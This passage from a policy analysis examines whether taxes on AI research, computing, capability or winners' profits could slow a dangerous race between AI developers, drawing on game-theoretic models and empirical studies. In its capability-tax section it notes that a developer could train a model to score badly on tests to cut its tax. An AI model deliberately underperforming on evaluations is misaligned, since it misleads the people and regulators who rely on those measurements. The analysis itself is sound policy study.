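or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams it is 75%. If two teams know each other's capabilities, it is 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks.

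Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a tax, but their formula suggests how one could backfire. If a tax on computing power halved every team's capability, μ would fall to 0.5, and the chance of disaster with two teams would rise from 50% to 75%. The teams would be closer in capability, so skimping on safety would decide the race more often. A tax that took the same amount of capability from every team would leave the gaps and the danger unchanged. However, the model leaves out time, so it doesn't count delaying a disaster as a benefit of a tax.

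Sharing the prize works better in this model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) suppose in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If two firms each pledge half, and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. The risk falls because losing matters less to a firm that values the winner's donations. If the firms placed no value on the donations, the pledge would act like a plain profits tax and change nothing.

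### When computing power costs more

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when the price of computing power changes. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes it more likely to win, but can also make its system harder to keep safe. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

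(safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

A tax on all computing power makes identical developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues find that this improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, β measures how quickly performance improves with it, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

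Suppose that safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, so α and β are both 0.5 and the threshold for θ is 1. A developer starts with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a tax halves its computing power without changing its mix of safety and performance work. The chance of disaster falls to 17% if θ is 1.5 and rises to 23% if θ is 0.5. Developers would also adjust the mix, which makes both changes smaller but doesn't reverse them.

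Nobody has a good estimate of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and others that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, and treat it as a case where cheaper computing power could improve safety. But that finding dates from 2022, and people might not be able to control a far more capable model even if it avoided harmful answers.

A government could also subsidise one developer instead of taxing them all. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the developer can spend its subsidised computing power on safety, and the chance of disaster can be as low as the government likes. A small subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, because the developer uses it to build a more capable system while its rivals are still close enough to compete.

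Supporting the more cautious developer isn't always the safest choice either. If one developer expects to lose more from a disaster, a subsidy can put it ahead and lead its less cautious rival to cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less cautious developer was safer. Its lead gave it less reason to take risks, and the cautious developer sacrificed less safety to catch up than its rival would have.

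These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions. In the model, developers can't enter or leave the race, so a tax that drove some of them out could have quite different effects.

### How the number of firms changes the answer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the risk of catastrophe. AGI could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

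They also find a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than this, each can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI, while with more, each can expect to lose but races anyway. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes a catastrophe on arrival less likely below the critical number and more likely above it.

A simplified version of the running example shows why the effect can reverse. It differs from the paper's model but produces the same pattern. Suppose each firm has a fixed budget and spends a share z of it on research for speed and the rest on safety. If the firm succeeds, its invention causes a catastrophe with probability z. This risk depends on how the firm divides its budget, not on the budget's size. Halving both kinds of spending makes the race last twice as long, so the firm does the same total safety work before it finishes.

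The prize, P, the loser's payoff and the interest rate are the same as before, and a catastrophe costs every firm as much as the prize, so D = $120 million. When a firm succeeds, it can expect to receive (1 − z)P − zD, and it gives up its place in the race, worth V. Its discovery rate is proportional to z, so it chooses the z that maximises

z × [(1 − z)P − zD − V]

which gives

z = (P − V)/(2(P + D))

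The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the mix only through V. A bigger budget brings the end of the race closer. If a firm expects to gain when the race ends, V rises, so the firm has more to lose and becomes more careful. If it expects a loss, V is negative and falls further, so the firm puts a larger share of its budget into speed.

In the table, the firms share a total budget that would give a combined discovery rate of 2 a year if they spent it all on speed. A tax then halves every budget.

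| Number of firms | V before the tax, $ million | Chance that the invention causes a catastrophe, before tax | After tax | Average wait, before tax | After tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 | 21.4% | 22.1% | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 | −17.0 | 28.5% | 27.9% | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |

With six firms racing, each expects to lose $17 million. A firm that stayed out while the other five raced would expect to lose $28 million, because it would face nearly the same danger with no chance of winning the prize. Tan's firms deploy early for a similar reason.

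The critical number in this example is 2 + P/D, or three firms. It would be six if a catastrophe cost each firm only $30 million, and it approaches two as that cost grows. So cutting the firms' budgets is more likely to make the invention safer when the firms themselves have more to lose from a catastrophe.

Either way, the tax changes the danger by less than one percentage point. Merging six firms into two with the same total budget would lower the danger by seven points. A tax heavy enough to drive firms out could therefore reduce the danger even if the remaining firms became slightly less careful.

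With two firms, the tax raises the chance that the invention will eventually cause a catastrophe, but it also delays the invention, so the chance of a catastrophe within five years falls from 19% to 15%. People who value the extra time, or who expect somebody outside the race to find better safety methods in the meantime, could still reasonably prefer the tax.

Taxing the winner would do much more to reduce the danger. In the simplest patent race, this has the same effect as taxing effort. In the AI race, halving the prize lowers the danger from 21% to 15% with two firms and from 29% to 20% with six, because firms keep their whole budgets but have less reason to hurry. In practice, investors might provide smaller budgets for a smaller prize, which would have some of the same effect as taxing resources.

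Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. According to the paper, a public AI project that puts safety first might also help, because private firms may respond by becoming more careful. Limiting competition has drawbacks that a model of catastrophe leaves out, such as higher prices and more power for the remaining companies.

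### A race between scientists

It is hard to observe how much safety work AI developers give up to move faster. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured a similar trade-off in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but the second gets some, so the race isn't winner-take-all.

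Structural biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. Its records show when a team reached certain stages of a project and whether another team was working on an identical or nearly identical protein at the same time. Hill and Stein counted these overlaps as races. The database also includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so they could measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein. Citation counts would have mixed the two.

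They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, based on facts known before the project began, such as how many papers already mentioned the protein. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

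Structures of high-potential proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker for them, which suggests that competition explains part of it. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they thought a project was very competitive.

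Hill and Stein's results are good evidence that skilled people sacrifice quality to be first, even when coming second is worth something. They are weaker evidence about a tax, because the study compared stronger and weaker competition, not larger and smaller budgets. The publicly funded groups faced a different reward, but nobody raised the cost of their experiments. The results therefore support reducing the reward for being first more than they support making research expensive.

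The harm was also repairable. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. AI developers can often fix an unsafe model after release too, but not if its first serious failure is a catastrophe. A scientist who rushes a protein structure also doesn't endanger rival laboratories. The online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is closer to AI but shares this limitation.

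### How far safety work can fall

AI companies can do more safety work without slowing capability research by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single lab that can take extra computing power for safety from either its customers or its capability research. In the baseline, customers give up services worth about two months of what they would normally receive during the takeoff, and the lab does more of the extra safety work early. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying the technology. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

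With the loss to customers held at that level, cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point, because slower research also hurts customers by delaying better models. Cutting research becomes more worthwhile if a larger loss to customers is allowed.

A tax on capability research alone could therefore lead labs to shift computing power to serving customers or to safety work, while a tax on all computing power would make safety work more expensive too. A government could also require a minimum amount of safety work, which made Gan's three-lab race safer even though the labs sped up. Or it could spend the revenue on safety research, a possibility Charles Jones has raised for a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI.

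In Jensen and colleagues' formula, a small tax makes a developer's system safer if

θβ × percentage fall in performance compute > α × percentage fall in safety compute

If a tax cuts performance compute by 30%, and α and β are equal, the developer's system becomes safer as long as safety compute falls by less than 16% when θ is 0.5, 30% when θ is 1, or 51% when θ is 2. A research tax therefore lowers the total risk only if the fall in speed reduces the chance of a catastrophe by more than any fall in safety work raises it.

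## What would an AI research tax be charged on?

In the patent race models, the tax falls on a firm's discovery rate, which no tax authority can see. A real tax has to be charged on something the government can measure, called the tax base. The table compares four possible bases for a tax on AI research.

| Tax base | What it measures | What it misses | Model that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | The cost of staff, computing and data | How much progress each dollar buys | Lee and Wilde's race, where firms pay as they go |
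| Computing used for research | One of the main research inputs | Better algorithms, data and staff | Gan's race, where labs choose a research share |
| Capability | How far the technology has advanced | Unreleased models and untested skills | Fudenberg and Koh's race, where danger depends on the leader's technology |
| The winner's profits | The prize that firms race for | Harm that happens before anyone profits | Doraszelski's winner-take-all race |

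### Research spending

Companies already report research spending to tax offices, usually to claim a subsidy for it. In the United States, a July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of domestic research, including software development, in the year they spend the money. They must spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years. They can also claim a research credit, which under the simpler of two methods is 14% of research spending above half their average for the previous three years.

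As the running example showed, a profits tax with a full deduction leaves the race unchanged. The credit does subsidize research, but by less than it appears to. A company that spends an extra dollar on research gets 14 cents now, but the dollar also raises its average research spending, which lowers the credit by 2.3 cents in each of the next three years. At an interest rate of 10%, the company gains about 8 cents overall.

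In the running example, an 8% subsidy would raise each firm's rate from 0.33 to 0.36. Reaching the best rate, 0.17, would take an 85% tax on spending. A developer that makes losses has to save its deductions and credits for later years, so they are worth less to it than to a profitable company like Google.

A government could base the tax on the definitions in the research tax credit. The credit covers wages and rented computing but not chips that a company owns, so the tax would have to add those. The definitions also treat safety research like any other research, so the tax would fall on safety research too unless it were exempt.

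The larger problem is that spending measures what research costs, which can change quickly. If the cost of every discovery rate in the running example halved, the best rate would rise to 0.26, and the tax needed to reach it would rise from 85% to 129% of spending. If the tax stayed at 85%, each firm would work at a rate of 0.32. Spending can also rise without any extra research if companies bid against each other for the same few scientists, and part of the tax may then come out of the scientists' pay.

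### Computing used for research

Computing power is easier to count than ideas, and researchers need it to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, a tax that halved research computing would slow progress by 27%. A company would need 76% more labour to make up for the slowdown. Some of that labour could come from AI agents, which also run on chips, so the tax would have to cover the computing they use.

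METR, an independent evaluator, attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50%, arguing that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments. If Tadepalli is right, research computing is a better tax base than it would be under METR's estimate.

A tax office would still need to know which computing goes to research. It couldn't tell an experiment from an answer to a customer by reading electricity meters or counting chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the chip type, the hours, the user and the data. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example of a company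 that isn't slowing down, 64% of computing goes to capability research and 19% to serving customers.

The hard part is deciding which jobs count as research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they can't give a crisp definition. A company could also mislabel its experiments or run them on undeclared chips. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, it would matter little for a lab with a research share of 64%, but it is a hundred times the 0.06% research share that Gan's common rule requires.

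Companies may start publishing some of this information without a tax. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing regular figures on how developers allocate computing, gave its own, and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor them.

The tax would also have to cover computing that companies supply to themselves. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on buying data-centre time would encourage large companies to build their own centres. They also warn that companies could move the work to another country.

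### How better algorithms erode the charge

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the amount of computing developers need to reach the same result falls about sixfold a year. If a government charges $6 in tax on the computing needed for a certain amount of progress, then a year later the same tax rate brings in only $1 for the same progress. At that pace, the tax per unit of progress halves in less than five months.

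The next table applies a sixfold gain to the running example. It assumes that computing is the only research cost, that its price stays the same, and that the government returns the tax revenue to the firms.

| | Before the gain | After the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per firm without a tax | 0.33 | 1.88 |
| Best rate per firm | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Rate per firm if the charge per operation doesn't change | 0.17 | 0.90 |
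| Charge needed for the best rate, as a share of computing cost | 85% | 239% |

The charge needs to rise less than sixfold because firms should do more research when it is cheaper. If the research were dangerous and the government wanted to hold firms at 0.17, the charge would have to rise about elevenfold. Better algorithms would reduce both the tax on each unit of progress and the firm's own costs, which had been limiting its research.

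A government could raise the charge on a schedule, but nobody knows how steep the schedule should be. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. After one year, a fixed charge would keep half its force if the gain were twofold and 2% if it were fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for models that reach a level others have already reached. The estimates vary partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they use, and partly because some have much better methods than others.

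Followers may escape most of a tax on computing because they can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the computing to train. In the race with two breakthroughs, the follower should have paid more than five times the leader's rate. A computing tax would instead tend to fall more heavily on the leader, which would make more sense if only the leader's progress were dangerous.

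A tax on computing would also encourage companies to shift their spending to other inputs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the tax were high, a company could spend more on data from human experts, which would not be taxed.

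In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to charge for computing in order to create this pressure to economise. They aim to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, and they argue that US controls on chip exports to China already pushed DeepSeek to develop more efficient methods. For a government that wants to slow a race, this pressure is a drawback, because the tax would encourage methods that weaken its own effect. Tradable permits would have the same problem. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a government would have to cut the number of permits by five sixths annually to hold progress steady.

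Rules based on a model's training computation have already run into this difficulty. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold used in California's law on frontier AI. Some of these models were more capable than any before them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the threshold could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would offset this tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months.

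### Capability

Taxing capability directly would avoid this erosion, because an algorithm that made an AI model more capable would also raise the tax. It would also fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a tax makes firms stop sooner only if it rises with the technology.

Ho and colleagues show how a government might measure capability. A single test is a poor measure because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests to estimate a capability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each test. A model's expected score on a test depends on C − D. It is 50% when C equals D and rises towards 100% as C increases. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

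In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms stopped at the jointly best point if a tax let them keep e^(−0.5x) of their profit after x years of development. If test scores rise by 0.55 units a year, that share becomes e^(−0.91C), where C is the rise in score since the start of the race. An error of 0.1 units in C would then change what a firm keeps by about 9%. That is a lot of money to depend on a test score, especially since Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other.

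A single capability score also hides differences between models. Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A company could lower its tax by specialising in skills that the tests don't measure. It could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Developers now want high scores, but the tax would give them a reason to get low ones. A government would also have to test models before release, since companies use them internally first.

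Pretraining loss would be harder to manipulate through specialised skills. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan replied that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

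Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) show how much that stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A tax on low loss would therefore have been higher for GPT-4.5, the less capable model. It would also have pushed companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could create new safety problems.

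### The winner's profits

In the simplest patent race, a tax on the prize slows firms as much as a tax on effort, without requiring the government to measure research. Faivre and Cen object that taxes on unusually high profits don't price particular harms at the margin. That is true of a harm like misinformation, which a company could reduce without earning less, but less true of racing, because firms make the extra effort to win the prize.

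Gan's race gives an idea of the rate. Every lab ends up with a business worth at least $500 billion, so a tax on anything above that would fall only on the winner's prize. Taking about 85% of the prize would slow the labs to a 37-month takeoff, with a 33% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Taking all of it would have the same effect as the lottery for the prize, which lowered the chance to 12%. A tax that starts at a high level of profit could be charged even if a real AI race has no moment when somebody wins.

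The windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits, is a voluntary version of this tax. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to share the benefits of AI more fairly. Companies might agree to it because such profits seem unlikely, so the expected cost is low when they sign.

Bova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of the pledge. Let τ be the share of the prize that each firm pledges, and m the share of a donated dollar's value that firms feel they have lost. The pledge then multiplies the enmity between them by

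(1 − τ)/(1 − τm)

If firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents, m is 0.4, and a pledge of five eighths halves the enmity. When two firms don't know how capable either of them is, this pledge removes the danger, which was 50%. It also raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.56, where 1 is the value of winning safely without a pledge. The payoff rises even though the winner gives away most of the prize, because the firms are far more likely to survive.

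The pledge reduces the danger less once firms can see who is ahead. Pledging the same five eighths then cuts the chance of disaster only from 67% to 42%, because two firms may be so close that even a small prize is worth a risk. Only pledging everything would remove the danger. Bova and colleagues still find that firms usually want to join at that stage, and that they gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up money while its rivals keep theirs.

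A prize tax could be hard to collect because the winner would have just become extremely powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about the same weakness in a company's promise, since a company with enough AI could disrupt the courts meant to enforce it. The company might also persuade the government to lower the tax, perhaps by pointing to foreign rivals.

Firms respond to the tax they expect to pay, so doubts about whether the winner will pay would weaken the tax long before anyone won. In the running example, if the treasury keeps the revenue, the tax has to cut the $120 million prize by $61.7 million to slow firms to the best rate. If firms think there is less than a 51% chance that the winner will pay, even a 100% tax won't slow them enough.

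A tax on spending or computing is more credible than a prize tax because the government collects it during the race. Dean and Larsen's audits would also help with a prize tax, since a government that knows what each company is building is less likely to be surprised by a winner it can't control.

### What politicians have proposed to tax

Faivre and Cen describe several American proposals to tax AI, as they stood in July 2026. None of them is aimed at racing.

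Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in their own shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes into account the energy data centres use. Virginia lawmakers approved a tax on data centres' electricity, which appears to be the first such tax in the country.

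Sanders's tax would collect the government's share before any company had won, which helps with credibility. On its own, it probably wouldn't slow research any more than a fully deductible profits tax would. But the fund might slow the race if it held shares in every leading developer and could vote them. When one developer took business from another, the fund would lose on one company's shares what it gained on the other's, so it would have a reason to hold them all back.

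An electricity tax falls on both research and customer service, and the rates under discussion are low compared with the cost of computing. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal by Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin for a charge of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce emissions. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so running it all year would add about $320 in tax.

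Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examined a wider range of taxes in 2025, including taxes on computing, on unusually high profits and on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models produce. They were mainly concerned with how governments could raise and redistribute money if AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital. A tax on tokens sold to customers could make a race worse in the short run. It would make serving customers less profitable while leaving research untaxed, so a lab might shift computing to research. But it would also reduce the future sales that make winning valuable, which would weaken the incentive to race.

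A tax aimed at racing might still be easier to pass than other rules for AI. Faivre and Cen note that the US Senate can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Congress used the simple-majority procedure in July 2025 to pass the law that restored the immediate deduction for research.
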